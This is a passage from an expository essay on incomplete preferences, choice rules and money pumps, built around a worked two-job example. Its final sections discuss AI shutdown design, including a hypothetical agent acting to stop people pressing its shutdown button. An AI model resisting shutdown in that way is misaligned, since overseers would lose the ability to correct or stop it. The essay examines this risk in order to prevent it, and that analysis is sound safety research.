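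Nakamura's model keeps a weaker version of independence. If p is better than q and p′ is better than q′, then a mixture of p and p′ is better than the same mixture of q and q′. This does not apply when both mixtures contain the same third option, because that option is not better than itself. With the ranges in the first table, a coin toss between J+ and K ranges from 6.7 to 7.9, and one between J and K ranges from 6.45 to 7.65. These ranges overlap, so the first toss is not better, even though it gives a better job on heads and the same job on tails.

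This consequence is hard to accept if "better" is about value, because a half chance of a small improvement is still worth having when nothing is given up for it. It is more acceptable in a theory of perception, because halving a difference can make it too small to notice. So the weaker axioms suit Luce's original purpose better than they suit the two jobs.

One could also defend interval orders by arguing that rational people must avoid the mutual-improvement pattern. Manzini and Mariotti (2004) argue this way in *How vague can one be?*, using postponed decisions instead of lotteries. Suppose a person can keep several options open and choose among them later. Their first axiom, which they consider uncontroversial, is that if a is better than b and c is better than d, keeping a and c open is better than keeping b and d open. They also assume that keeping two options open is better than taking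 either one if and only if the person cannot rank them, and that adding a dominated option makes no difference. From these axioms they derive an interval order.

The first axiom is doubtful when the mutual-improvement pattern occurs. Keeping J+ and K open is better than taking J+, since the two jobs are unranked. For the same reason, keeping K+ and J open is better than taking K+. The axiom then implies that keeping all four jobs open is better than keeping only J+ and K+ open. But J and K add nothing once their improved versions are available. K was worth keeping open alongside J+ only because K+ was unavailable, so its value should not carry over to the larger set. Someone who accepts the pattern has good reason to reject the axiom for overlapping sets like these.

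### A coin, two boxes and a small improvement

Unanimous expected utility can leave J and K unranked and still rank some lotteries over them. Caspar Hare described such a case in 2010, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. In a version with the two jobs, a fair coin toss determines which contract goes into which of two closed boxes, and the second box always gets the small improvement.

| | Heads | Tails |
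|---|---|---|
| First box | J | K |
| Second box | K+ | J+ |

If the coin landed heads, the second box contains K+, which is not better than J. If it landed tails, the second box contains J+, which is not better than K. You do not know how the coin landed. Is the second box better?

Every utility function in the set favours the second box, which has an expected value of 7.5 at every weight, compared with 7 for the first. Any other function that counts the changes to J and K as improvements must also favour the second box, because its advantage is always half the value of improving J plus half the value of improving K.

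Everyone who has a permissible preference ordering and maximizes expected utility prefers the second box, so it is better on Rabinowicz's account. This conflicts with Complementary Dominance, the principle that one option is better than another only if its outcome is better in at least one state. The principle seems a harmless addition to ordinary dominance, on which an option is better if its outcome is better in every state.

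Those who deny that the second box is better can appeal to what you would think if you knew more. If you looked inside both boxes, you would be permitted to take the first one whatever you found. They can argue that, since you know this before you look, you can't be required to take the second one now. If anything, not knowing how the coin landed should make you less entitled to a firm preference.

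The weights suggest an answer. This table shows how much more the second box's content is worth than the first's:

| Weight on first attribute | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.7 | +1.7 | +0.5 |

You need a weight near 0.6 to justify taking the first box after heads, but a weight near 0.4 to justify taking it after tails. No single weight justifies both choices, and with either weight you have more to gain than to lose from the second box. Anyone who appeals to better information overlooks this by considering the two states separately, which resembles the mistake of giving J and K separate ranges.

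Someone who believes in real gaps can resist this answer. If J and K are incomparable in Raz's sense, and the functions only represent the order, there may be no fact about how large the loss or gain would be. In that case the average of 0.5 has no independent meaning, and they need another reason to prefer the second box.

Probabilities supply one. Imagine a third box that contains J+ after heads and K+ after tails. Its content is better than the first box's in both states, so it is better by ordinary dominance. The second and third boxes each offer an even chance of J+ and K+. If that makes them equally good, the second must also be better than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that it matters which side of the coin goes with which job, although nobody cares about the coin. They can reply that it determines which job you would give up in each state. That is consistent,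 but it means that we cannot evaluate a lottery just by its outcomes and their probabilities, as most theories of choice under risk assume we can.

Whether the case violates Complementary Dominance also depends on what the functions represent. If they are sharpenings of "better", it does not, because at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 the second box has the better content in at least one state. So it is true that its content is better in some state, though it may be indeterminate which. The same holds if the functions are rival theories, one of which is true. The case violates the principle only if K+ is definitely not better than J and J+ is definitely not better than K, as Rabinowicz holds. He therefore has to give up Complementary Dominance, which a supporter of vagueness can keep. But he can still explain why the second box is better, because his account requires a preference for it.

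Degrees in a fuzzy relation behave similarly. In each state, the content of the second box is better to degree 0.71, but the box as a whole is better to degree 1. We therefore cannot calculate the degree to which the second box is better by averaging the degrees for the contents, just as we could not calculate a compound claim's degree from those of its parts.

Ryan Doody goes further in *Hard Choices Made Harder* and proves that no decision theory for people with such divided preferences can satisfy all of a small set of constraints that are each plausible on their own. The boxes example already requires us to give up either Complementary Dominance or evaluating lotteries by their probabilities, and giving up Complementary Dominance seems better.

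A harder case compares a coin toss between J and K with a guaranteed job that scores 6.9 on both attributes. The toss has an expected value of 7 at every weight and the guaranteed job has a value of 6.9, so every function favours the toss. In the case of the boxes, J+ was better than J and K+ was better than K, though they appeared in different states. Here neither J nor K is better than the guaranteed job, so the argument from the third box does not apply.

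This verdict is also less secure, because it assumes that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes on the scores' own scale. Someone cautious about risk might use curved functions, on which a bad outcome counts for more than an equally large good one. If the set includes such functions, the toss and the certain job may be unranked. This caution doesn't affect the ranking of the two boxes, because the second still has a higher value on every function that registers the two small improvements.

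## Which option should an optimizer pick from a fixed set?

The job that scores 6.9 on both attributes is unranked against both J and K. Whether an optimizer should ever pick such a job depends on its choice rule. With a complete ranking, the optimizer should take the top option or any option tied for the top. The other models can leave several options at the top that are unranked against each other, and they support different rules for which to keep.

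Let M be a slightly worse job of the same kind (unrelated to the job called M in the voting cycle), with scores (6.8, 6.8), so that it is worth 6.8 at every weight. J is worth more than M when the weight on the first attribute is above about 0.467, and K is worth more than M when that weight is below about 0.533. Neither is better than M at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so M is undominated, meaning that no other option in the set is better than it. But at every weight either J or K is worth at least 7, so M is never the best of the three.

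### What each rule keeps

In a semiorder, an option remains eligible if its value is within the threshold of the highest value in the set. If the value is the average score and the threshold is 0.3, J and K have a value of 7 and M is 0.2 below them, so all three remain eligible.

In an interval order, an option stays if the upper end of its range is at least as high as the highest lower end in the set. J and K both range from 6.4 to 7.6, and M's range is the single point 6.8, so again all three stay.

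A multi-utility model supports two rules. One keeps every undominated option, including M. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed the other, which keeps only the options that are best on at least one utility function and so drops M.

Orlovski (1983), in *Problems of Decision-Making with Fuzzy Information*, describes the analysis of a decision as discarding options for which better ones exist. In a fuzzy relation, being better is a matter of degree, so his rule (usually under the spelling "Orlovsky") gives each option x a degree of non-domination:

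1 − the largest value of r(y, x) − r(x, y) for any option y in the set,

where r(y, x) is the degree to which y is at least as good as x. If we use shares of weights, J is at least as good as M at two-thirds of the weights, and M is at least as good as J at one-third. The difference is 1/3, and it is the same for K, so M's degree is 2/3. J and K have degree 1, because nothing beats either of them at more than half the weights. An optimizer can then take the option with the highest degree, or keep every option whose degree reaches a cut-off.

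The table also shows what happens when J+ joins the set.

| Rule | Keeps from J, K, M | Keeps from J, J+, K, M |
|---|---|---|
| Semiorder (threshold 0.3) | J, K, M | J+ |
| Interval order | J, K, M | J, J+, K |
| Undominated options | J, K, M | J+, K |
| Levi's rule | J, K | J+, K |
| Orlovsky's rule, highest degree | J, K | J+ |
| Orlovsky's rule, cut-off of 0.5 | J, K, M | J+, K |

Because the ranges of J and J+ overlap, the interval rule keeps J even though J+ is better on both attributes. Anyone who uses ranges should therefore remove dominated options first. The semiorder and the highest-degree rule wrongly drop K as soon as J improves slightly, although J+ and K are supposed to be unranked.

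### Is it ever reasonable to choose M?

Both readings of the weights favour Levi's rule. If the weights are sharpenings of "better", then on every sharpening some job is better than M, although it is indeterminate which job. If they are permissible preferences, nobody who acts on one of them would take M.

A coin toss between J and K is worth more than M at every weight. More generally, the minimax theorem implies that when the weights form an unbroken range, any option that isn't best at some weight is worse at every weight than some lottery over the other options. An optimizer that can choose lotteries therefore has no reason to keep M, provided, as before, that no function in the set is averse to risk.

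The case for M is strongest if the functions come from rival theories and only one theory is true. If the true weight is 0.4, taking J instead of K loses 1.2, while taking M loses 0.8. If it is 0.6, the same holds with J and K exchanged. M therefore has the smallest worst-case loss of the three jobs. A coin toss between J and K reduces the worst expected loss to 0.6, but it may still result in the wrong job, so someone who wants to avoid a large actual loss could reasonably take M, although none of the utility functions contains that criterion.

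Levi's rule also requires more information than the order contains. If we replace M with a job that scores 7.2 on both attributes, the new job is also unranked with J and K, but Levi's rule keeps it because it is the best of the three at a weight of 0.5. If only the weights 0.4 and 0.6 are admissible, the order over all possible jobs stays the same, but the rule drops the new job because it is best at neither weight. An optimizer that stores only which options are better than which therefore cannot apply Levi's rule, and one that can apply it needs a reason to include the intermediate weights.

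### What happens when the set changes?

Suppose an optimizer keeps exactly the options that no other option beats, according to some fixed relation. Its choices then satisfy two conditions that Sen identified in 1971, as Brandt and Dong (2022) explain in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*:

- Contraction: an option that survives in a set also survives in every smaller set that contains it.
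- Expansion: an option that survives in each of two sets also survives when we merge them.

Conversely, any choices that satisfy both conditions come from a relation without cycles. Levi's rule satisfies contraction, since an option that is best at some weight is still best at that weight when other options are removed. But it violates expansion, because it keeps M against J alone and against K alone, but not against both. So no relation between pairs of options can reproduce the rule. In *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, Stewart (2020) studies a more general rule, which keeps the options that are undominated according to at least one relation in a set.

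Stronger conditions distinguish the kinds of order. Contraction and expansion characterize strict partial orders when combined with the condition that removing options that did not survive never creates new survivors. For interval orders, Brandt and Dong's results show that contraction is enough together with the condition that merging two sets preserves all the survivors of at least one of them. The mutual-improvement pattern violates this second condition. J and K+ both survive in {J, K+}, and K and J+ both survive in {K, J+}, but when we merge the sets, J+ eliminates J and K+ eliminates K.

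Jamison and Lau stated conditions on a consumer's demand that are necessary and sufficient for the order it reveals to be a semiorder. They published a correction in 1975, in the same issue of *Econometrica* as Fishburn's note *Semiorders and Choice Functions* (1975). *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) compares Jamison and Lau's first theorem with the more basic result that if an agent always picks an option that no other available option beats, the relation cannot contain a cycle.

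A later characterization makes the consistency conditions explicit. Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, proves that choices from a finite set of options come from a semiorder exactly when they satisfy contraction and a condition called Occasional Optimality. This condition requires every set to have a survivor x such that, in any other set containing x,

- if any member of the original set survives, x survives too; and
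- adding a member of the original set eliminates nothing.

In a semiorder, the option with the highest value always qualifies as x. Occasional Optimality fails when K is unranked with J, J+ and J++, which is the 3+1 pattern that the semiorder axioms exclude. In the set of J+ and K, both options survive, but neither qualifies as x. J+ does not qualify because K survives alongside J++ and J+ does not. K does not qualify because adding J+ to the set of J and K eliminates J.

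A complete ranking also requires that if two options both survive in a set, and one of them still survives when more options are added, the other must too. The small-improvement case violates this condition. J and K both survive when they are the only options, but when J+ is added, only K and J+ survive.

In Frick's main model, the threshold grows with the size of the set, because people discriminate less well when they have many options. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 for two jobs and 0.3 for three. M is then ruled out when J is the only other option, but can be chosen once K is added, which violates contraction. Tyson shows that weakening contraction in a suitable way is equivalent to assuming that people perceive fewer of their own preferences in larger sets. This may describe a person or machine with limited attention, but it is a poor reason to keep M, since adding K gives M another competitor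 without making M any better.

### Does Orlovsky's rule rank the options?

Degrees of non-domination are numbers, so the rule can rank or tie any two options in a given set. In the set of J, K and M, it ties J and K at the top and places M below them. But the ranking depends on which options are in the set. Suppose an employer offers a new version of K with both scores 0.1 higher.

| Option | Degree before | Degree after |
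|---|---|---|
| New version of K | not available | 1 |
| J | 1 | 0.92 |
| M | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| K | 1 | 0 |

K used to rank above M and now ranks below it, although neither job has changed. K's degree falls to 0 because the new version is better at every weight, while M still has a higher value than the new version at a quarter of the weights. The degree makes sense as a measure of how strong the objection is to choosing each option, but not of how good the options are.

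The top of the ranking is more stable because, with two attributes, the job that wins at more than half the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 is always the one with the higher total score. So the options with degree 1 are exactly those with the highest total score. An optimizer that picks the highest degree therefore behaves as if it used only the weight 0.5, which should worry anyone who wants to avoid a complete ranking.

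With three attributes, even the top choice can change inconsistently. In the voting cycle, each of the three jobs loses to one of the others at two-thirds of the weightings and beats it at the other third, so all three tie for the highest degree, 2/3. If we remove one job, the winner of the remaining pair rises to 1 and the loser stays at 2/3. The loser was permissible when there were three jobs but is not when there are two, which violates contraction. With voters in place of weightings, this is the minimax rule for elections. To guarantee an option of degree 1 in every finite set, the relation "wins at more weightings than it loses" must not contain a cycle. *A necessary and sufficient condition for the existence of Orlovsky's choice set* (1988) connects the existence of fully undominated options with this kind of acyclicity.

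With a cut-off, whether an option survives depends on a fixed relation, so contraction holds. A cut-off just above 0 keeps every option except those that another beats at every weight, and a cut-off of 1 keeps only the options that lose no comparison by majority. But a cut-off above 2/3 eliminates every option in the voting cycle, and the degrees do not justify choosing one cut-off over another, so that choice needs a separate justification.

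### How many options can remain?

Three jobs are easy to inspect. An optimizer may have to search a million options, and then the number of survivors matters.

Suppose each option has two attributes with independent random scores and no ties, and we remove only the options that another option beats on both. If we sort the options from best to worst on the first attribute, the option in position k survives exactly when it has the highest second score among the first k options, which happens with probability 1/k. The expected number of survivors among n options is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n. For a million options, this is about 14.

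With three attributes, the option in position k survives if none of those before it beats it on both remaining attributes. About ln k of the first k options pass that test, so the probability is about (ln k)/k. Repeating this step for each further attribute gives an expected number of roughly

(ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!

For a million options and three attributes, the formula gives about 95, and the exact expectation is about 104. With five attributes, the exact expectation rises to almost 1,900, because each extra attribute gives an option another way to avoid being worse in every respect.

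Limits on the weights can reduce these numbers sharply. If two attributes have independent scores spread evenly over the same range, and the weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, only about 1.3 options survive on average, however large the set is. But this depends on some options scoring well on both attributes. If every option has a total score of 14, like J and K, and no two are identical, none is better than any other at every weight, so all million survive. Employers who pay more to compensate for bad working conditions make job offers more like this second case.

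Under a semiorder, the number of options that no other option beats grows in proportion to the size of the set, rather than more slowly. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 0.3, about 3 per cent of the options remain, or 30,000 out of a million.

An optimizer can find the undominated options without comparing every pair, which would take about 500 billion comparisons for a million options. With two attributes, it needs only each option's value at the two extreme weights, 0.4 and 0.6. It sorts the options by their value at 0.4, from highest to lowest, and keeps each one whose value at 0.6 exceeds that of every option before it. Levi's rule instead requires checking, for each option, whether there is an admissible weight at which no other option has a higher value. When linear inequalities define the admissible weights, this is a linear programming problem, which remains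 practical with many attributes.

### Choosing among the remainder

An optimizer that has to act must still pick one survivor. Giving each survivor an equal chance does not introduce a ranking, since J and K each have a chance of one half, and so do J+ and K. But the chances depend on how many similar options are available. If we add a job that scores (4.1, 9.9), which is almost the same as K and unranked with both J and K, J's chance falls to one third, although the person's alternatives have hardly changed.

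An optimizer can avoid this problem by drawing a weight at random and choosing the best option at that weight. J is still chosen half the time, and M is never chosen. Each draw uses a complete ranking, but the ranking can differ between draws. The drawback is that each option's chance of being chosen depends on how we distribute the weights, as the fuzzy degrees did.

One could also give each survivor a fixed number and choose it with probability proportional to that number, as in the theory of random choice that Luce published in 1959. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, combines that theory with Luce's earlier thresholds. The numbers then form a complete ranking of the options, even if the optimizer does not always choose the highest. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), breaking ties, at random or otherwise, can change the structure of a person's choices and make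 them less rational.

Using a second criterion to choose among the options that survive the first stage avoids chance. If that criterion ranks all the options and never places a worse option above a better one, as the total score does, its highest-ranked option is undominated and always survives the first stage. The partial order then makes no difference to the choice, because maximizing the second criterion from the start gives the same result.

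If the second criterion can conflict with betterness, the partial order does affect what the optimizer picks, but its choices may be inconsistent. Suppose it picks whichever survivor arrived first, and the offers arrived in the order J, K, J+. Its pairwise choices then form a cycle, because it takes J+ over J as the better job, J over K because J came first, and K over J+ because K came first. From all three jobs it takes K, but if J+ is withdrawn it switches to J. Tversky's lexicographic semiorders can produce cycles in the same way. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) generalizes them into a full model of choice, but presents it as a model of bounded rationality, not as a standard for an optimizer.

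The optimizer can settle the choice without a complete ranking by asking the person whose choice it is. If they prefer J to K, the weights below 0.5 drop out. At every remaining weight, J is at least as good as K and better than M, so the optimizer can stop asking and pick J. K+ and J are still unranked, because K+ is worth more than J at 0.5 and less at 0.6, but the optimizer doesn't need to rank them to choose from this set.

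This works well if the person has a preference that the optimizer has not recorded. If the person is undecided, a forced answer may create a preference instead of revealing one, and the reversals that Nielsen and Rigotti found suggest that such a preference may not last. Recording the answer as a limit on the weights would also make J+ better than K from then on, so the model would no longer pass test 1. Treating a forced answer as settling only the current choice is safer, although an optimizer that keeps no record of its earlier picks may have other problems over a series of choices.

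## What goes wrong over a sequence of choices, and can it be prevented?

An optimizer that makes each choice separately can end up with a worse job than it started with, even if it never swaps a job for a worse one. Suppose it holds J+ and an employer offers it K. The two jobs are unranked, so it may swap. Another employer then offers it J, which is unranked with K, so it may swap again. It now holds J, which is worse than J+ on both attributes. This can continue, because J is unranked with a version of K that scores 0.5 less on both attributes, and that job is unranked with a version of J that scores 0.5 less on both. Every two swaps can lower the score on both attributes by another 0.5.

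A threshold allows a similar loss on a single scale. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the optimizer starts with a job worth 9.7. It then makes ten swaps, each to a job worth 0.27 less. Each loss is below the threshold, so the new job never counts as worse than the one before. But the last job is worth 7, so the optimizer has lost 2.7, or nine times the threshold.

Philosophers call a series of trades a money pump if it makes someone pay for something they could have kept for free. The optimizer could have refused any of these swaps without acting against its ranking. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls such a pump non-forcing and points out that it is an unreliable way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may end up only trading K for J+. But the loss can also happen without an exploiter, if offers happen to arrive in an unlucky order.

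### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. In Broome's version, the student faces this choice twice. On the first day he could leave by a fairly safe route, but he decides to stay. By the next day that route has closed, and he decides to leave by a more dangerous one. Neither decision seems wrong on its own, but he could have made the same journey more safely the day before. Staying corresponds to K, the safer journey to J+ and the dangerous journey to J.

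Broome first supposes that the gap is hard, not vague, and considers three explanations of what might protect the student from this result.

One answer, which Broome himself used to give, is that the student forms an intention to stay when he decides to stay, and people's intentions usually last until they carry them out. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. But the student can think again and change his mind, so this protection is weak.

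Broome develops another answer from Chang's idea that people can create reasons by making commitments. If the student commits himself to his mother, staying may become better for him than either journey, and it would then be wrong to leave the next day. But Chang accepts that people sometimes drift into a decision without committing themselves. And even when people do make commitments, those commitments may leave their options unranked.

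*Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012) gives the remaining answer. The student may prefer staying to the safer journey, or the dangerous journey to staying, but not both, because he also prefers the safer journey to the dangerous one and the three preferences would form a cycle. The same holds for the two jobs. Preferring K to J+ requires a weight below about 0.458 on the first attribute, and preferring J to K requires one above 0.5, so no single weight allows both.

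Broome asks why cyclic preferences should be impermissible. If they are impermissible because they can lead to results like the student's, we still have no independent explanation of his mistake. Rabinowicz argues instead that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it to a higher degree, and degrees cannot form a cycle. But then the student never had cyclic preferences, so he must have changed his mind overnight, which people are generally allowed to do. Broome concludes that if the gap is hard, the student may have done nothing wrong.

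### On every sharpening, one of the swaps was wrong

Broome's own solution assumes that the gap is vague. In the jobs example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is then a sharpening of "better", and a swap is wrong on a sharpening if it gives up the job that is better at that weight.

| Weight on first attribute | Giving up J+ for K | Giving up K for J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.458 | allowed | wrong |
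| 0.458 to 0.5 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | wrong | allowed |

At every weight, at least one of the two swaps is wrong. Someone who makes both therefore definitely does something wrong, although it is indeterminate which swap is wrong.

Broome adds that permissibility comes in degrees. Choosing J over K is permissible at half the weights, while choosing J+ over K would have been permissible at 71 per cent of them. So the student should be less inclined to leave on the second day than on the first, yet he stays on the first day and leaves on the second. This diagnosis is plausible, though Rabinowicz's permissible orderings allow similar degrees of permissibility for hard gaps.

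However, judged by the degrees, the earlier choice is more to blame than the later swap. Giving up J+ for K is wrong at 71 per cent of the weights, and giving up K for J at only 50 per cent. Broome allows that the fault may lie mostly in the decision to stay if the safer journey was close to being definitely better than staying.

His solution is better at assigning fault than at preventing the loss. An optimizer that holds K and is offered J finds the swap permissible at half the weights, whether or not it was ever offered J+. It could avoid the loss by always taking the option that more weights favour, which would lead it to keep J+. But for jobs with two attributes, that rule amounts to ranking them by total score.

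Elson argues, in an unpublished paper that Broome discusses, that the student's history does make a difference because he ought not to make both decisions. Once he has irrevocably decided to stay, he can meet this requirement only by refusing the dangerous journey, so he ought to refuse it. Broome replies that the requirement may lapse after the first decision. If both journeys were definitely better than staying and the student wrongly stayed on the first day, he ought to take the dangerous journey on the second, because it would be his best remaining option. Broome thinks a student whose options are unranked may also regret staying and accept some loss to reverse his decision.

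This shows that past choices do not always bind us, but an optimizer may still benefit from following a rule about them, whether or not it has a duty to.

### Remembering what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes such a rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay about artificial agents. Applied to betterness, the rule is never to take an option worse than one already turned down, where giving up an option in a swap counts as turning it down. An optimizer that has given up J+ for K will refuse J, but it may still return to J+ or accept J++.

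The rule also stops the slide in the threshold case. After one swap the optimizer has a job worth 9.43. The next offer, worth 9.16, is 0.54 below the original job and therefore worse than it, so the optimizer refuses. However small the steps are, it can never fall more than one threshold below the best job it has turned down.

If the optimizer can always follow the rule, it ends with an option that is not worse than any it met along the way, so it could have chosen the same option if all of them had been available at once. With several utility functions, however, this does not limit the loss at any particular weight. The optimizer may swap J+ for K, and then K for a job that scores (1, 12.1). This job is not worse than either, because at a weight of 0.4 it is worth 7.66, slightly more than K and well above J+. But at a weight of 0.6 it is worth only 5.44, compared with 8.1 for J+.

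Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The rule could require this only if every option at some later point were worse than something the agent could have had earlier. An agent that foresaw this would have taken the better option at the start.

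After a surprise, the rule can still forbid every available option. Suppose an optimizer swaps J++ for K, and K's employer then unexpectedly cuts both of K's scores by 1. Suppose also that J+ is available. J+ is better than the reduced K at every weight, but both are worse than J++, so the rule forbids both. The obvious repair is to use the rule only as a tie-breaker. The optimizer first discards any option that is worse than another available one. It then discards any that are worse than something it turned down, unless that would leave nothing. Here it takes J+.

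The repaired rule also gives the right answer when both journeys are better than staying, and it lets the optimizer act on new information. If that information excludes every weight up to 0.5, J is better than K, and an optimizer that once gave up J+ for K may now take J. But someone who changes their mind without new information, as Broome's student does, must keep K until offered something that is at least as good as J+ or unranked with it.

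How much the optimizer has to remember depends on the model. In a semiorder, it needs to remember only the highest value it has turned down. In an interval order, it needs only the highest lower end among the ranges of the options it has turned down. In a multi-utility model, it needs a list of options, though it can delete any that are worse than another on the list. If all the jobs have the same total score, as J and K do, it can never delete any. A person also has to remember the options accurately. Someone who drinks Luce's cups of coffee one after another would need to compare the latest cup with their memory of one they finished long ago.

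### Does the rule complete the ranking?

After the swap from J+ to K, the rule makes the optimizer act as if K were better than J and every other job that is worse than J+, but leaves it free to swap K for J+ or J++, or to keep K. The optimizer therefore hasn't come to treat J+ and K as equally good, because it would then have to prefer J++ to K.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, objected that a rule like this still completes an agent's preferences, but only as each decision comes up. Thornley replied that the preferences would become complete only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

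Petersen (2023) gives a more precise answer in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His rule for choosing plans also uses past options only to break ties, so it never requires a choice against the agent's preferences. The rule closes no gaps unless unforeseen options appear, in which case it can close some. Even then, the agent can still choose any available option that is not worse than any option at all, including when several such options are unranked with each other. For example, among J, J+, J++, K and K+, the agent can always choose either J++ or K+.

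Petersen also proves that at least as many options remain open as there are "comparability classes", groups of options that are all comparable with each other but not with any option outside the group. This result assumes that comparability is transitive. The jobs violate that assumption, because J is comparable with J+++, and J+++ with K, but J is not comparable with K. The bound therefore does not apply to the jobs, or to any other case that passes tests 1 and 4.

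### Is a rejected option a sunk cost?

Gustafsson rejects backward-looking rules of this kind. When you hold K and someone offers you J, you can no longer have J+, so he regards it as a sunk cost. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what you can still reach from that point, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Swapping K for J is then not irrational. Since the two swaps together leave you with J when you could have kept the better J+, the mistake must be the swap of J+ for K. He also holds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what you will do later. So if you know that an offer of J will follow, you should refuse K, even if you would later refuse to swap it for J.

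This precaution requires foresight instead of memory, but Gustafsson shows that it exposes people to a worse money pump. In his example, applied to the jobs, you hold J++ and know that you will receive up to four offers in this order, and that accepting one ends the series.

1. J+
2. J
3. K+
4. K

If you refuse all four offers, you keep J++. You can decide what to do by working backwards. At the last offer, J++ and K are unranked, so you might take either. At the third, accepting gives you K+, while refusing might leave you with the worse job K and cannot lead to anything better than K+, so you accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between J and K+, which are unranked, so you might take either. At the first, accepting gives you J+, while refusing might leave you with J and, given your later choices, cannot lead to anything better than J+. So you accept J+, although you could have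 kept J++ by refusing every offer. Gustafsson takes this as an argument that rational preferences must be complete.

Someone who follows the memory rule escapes this problem, because they will not take J after refusing J+, or K after refusing K+. If they refuse the first offer, they can therefore expect to end with K+ or J++, and neither is worse than J+. The argument depends on the claim that rejected options are sunk costs. This is plausible for a person who considers each choice afresh, but less plausible for an optimizer whose designer chooses a rule for the whole sequence, because J++ is still available when the designer chooses.

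The pump also needs the mutual-improvement pattern, here with J++ over J and K+ over K, so it fails against an agent whose preferences form an interval order or a semiorder. Gustafsson counts such preferences as irrational if they contain gaps that remain when one option is made slightly worse but disappear when the other is made worse at all. He therefore requires something close to the symmetry that made test 2 hard to reject.

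### Would an artificial agent complete its own preferences?

Thornley's essay criticizes a common argument in AI safety. The argument is that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one, and that advanced AI will avoid such strategies and so will maximize expected utility. Thornley finds that none of the theorems people cite states this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern expected-utility theorem assumes completeness and is not about such strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is about them, but it also assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments, which the memory rule is meant to answer. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* examines the same argument and suggests that how we model an AI system's decisions may sometimes matter less than what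 goals, if any, the system is likely to develop.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences would gain by completing them. Their argument applies to every small-improvement case, where one option is better than another and a third is not ranked against either. In their example, two friends sharing a pizza can each veto a change of topping, so they keep the current one unless both prefer the new one.

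The same thing can happen with jobs. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start with J or K, and then receives two offers, each equally likely to be K or J+. If it accepts only jobs better than its current one, it ends with J 12.5 per cent of the time, J+ 37.5 per cent and K 50 per cent. Now suppose it decides in advance always to swap J for K, and tosses a coin once to decide whether it will also swap K for J+. It then ends with J+ or K, each half the time, so the chance of K is unchanged and the chance of J has shifted to J+. Whichever way the coin lands, a single utility function fits the agent's new preferences.

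Thornley replied in the comments that the agent does badly only because it follows a short-sighted rule. It could instead plan ahead, reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something better, and choose freely among the rest. Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answered that an agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what it expects to do later. If it fails to foresee an offer, it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

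Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but points out that this helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose that half the time the agent can get J+ only by first choosing K over J, and half the time it can get K+ only by first choosing J over K. Whichever job the designer makes the agent favour, the agent will miss the improved job half the time.

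Petersen's main result supports planning by showing that an agent following Petersen's rule never ends up with a plan worse than another available one, even when chance affects the outcome. Wentworth objected that the agent still completes its preferences, only at the start, since it acts as if they were complete once it has picked a plan. Petersen answered that picking an option does not show a preference for it, because the agent might pick a different one if it faced the same options again.

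Wentworth's description is largely accurate for the two jobs. If the agent can randomize, any plan that no other plan beats at every weight is the best plan at some weight, as with single choices. An agent that carries out such a plan acts as if it used that weight throughout. But nothing fixes the weight in advance, and the agent may act on a different one in a new problem. So planning does not make J better than K, although it can make the agent's behaviour within one plan indistinguishable from that of an agent with a complete ranking.

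The difference matters because Thornley wants to design AI systems that let people shut them down. The proposal is that an agent should lack any preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that it will not spend resources on influencing the shutdown button. Wentworth worries that an agent that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button would act to stop people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that leaving both plans permissible is not enough to prevent this, but replies that other requirements in Thornley's proposal are supposed to.

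More recent work questions how much incomplete preferences contribute to the solution. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for incomplete preferences, but handles the shutdown instruction by giving it absolute priority over the agent's other tasks rather than leaving it unranked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes that one theorem behind the problem describes an agent's preferences when nobody has asked it to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about what people want is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying and evading it. An agent with complete preferences could therefore respect the request, provided it cares about what people want.
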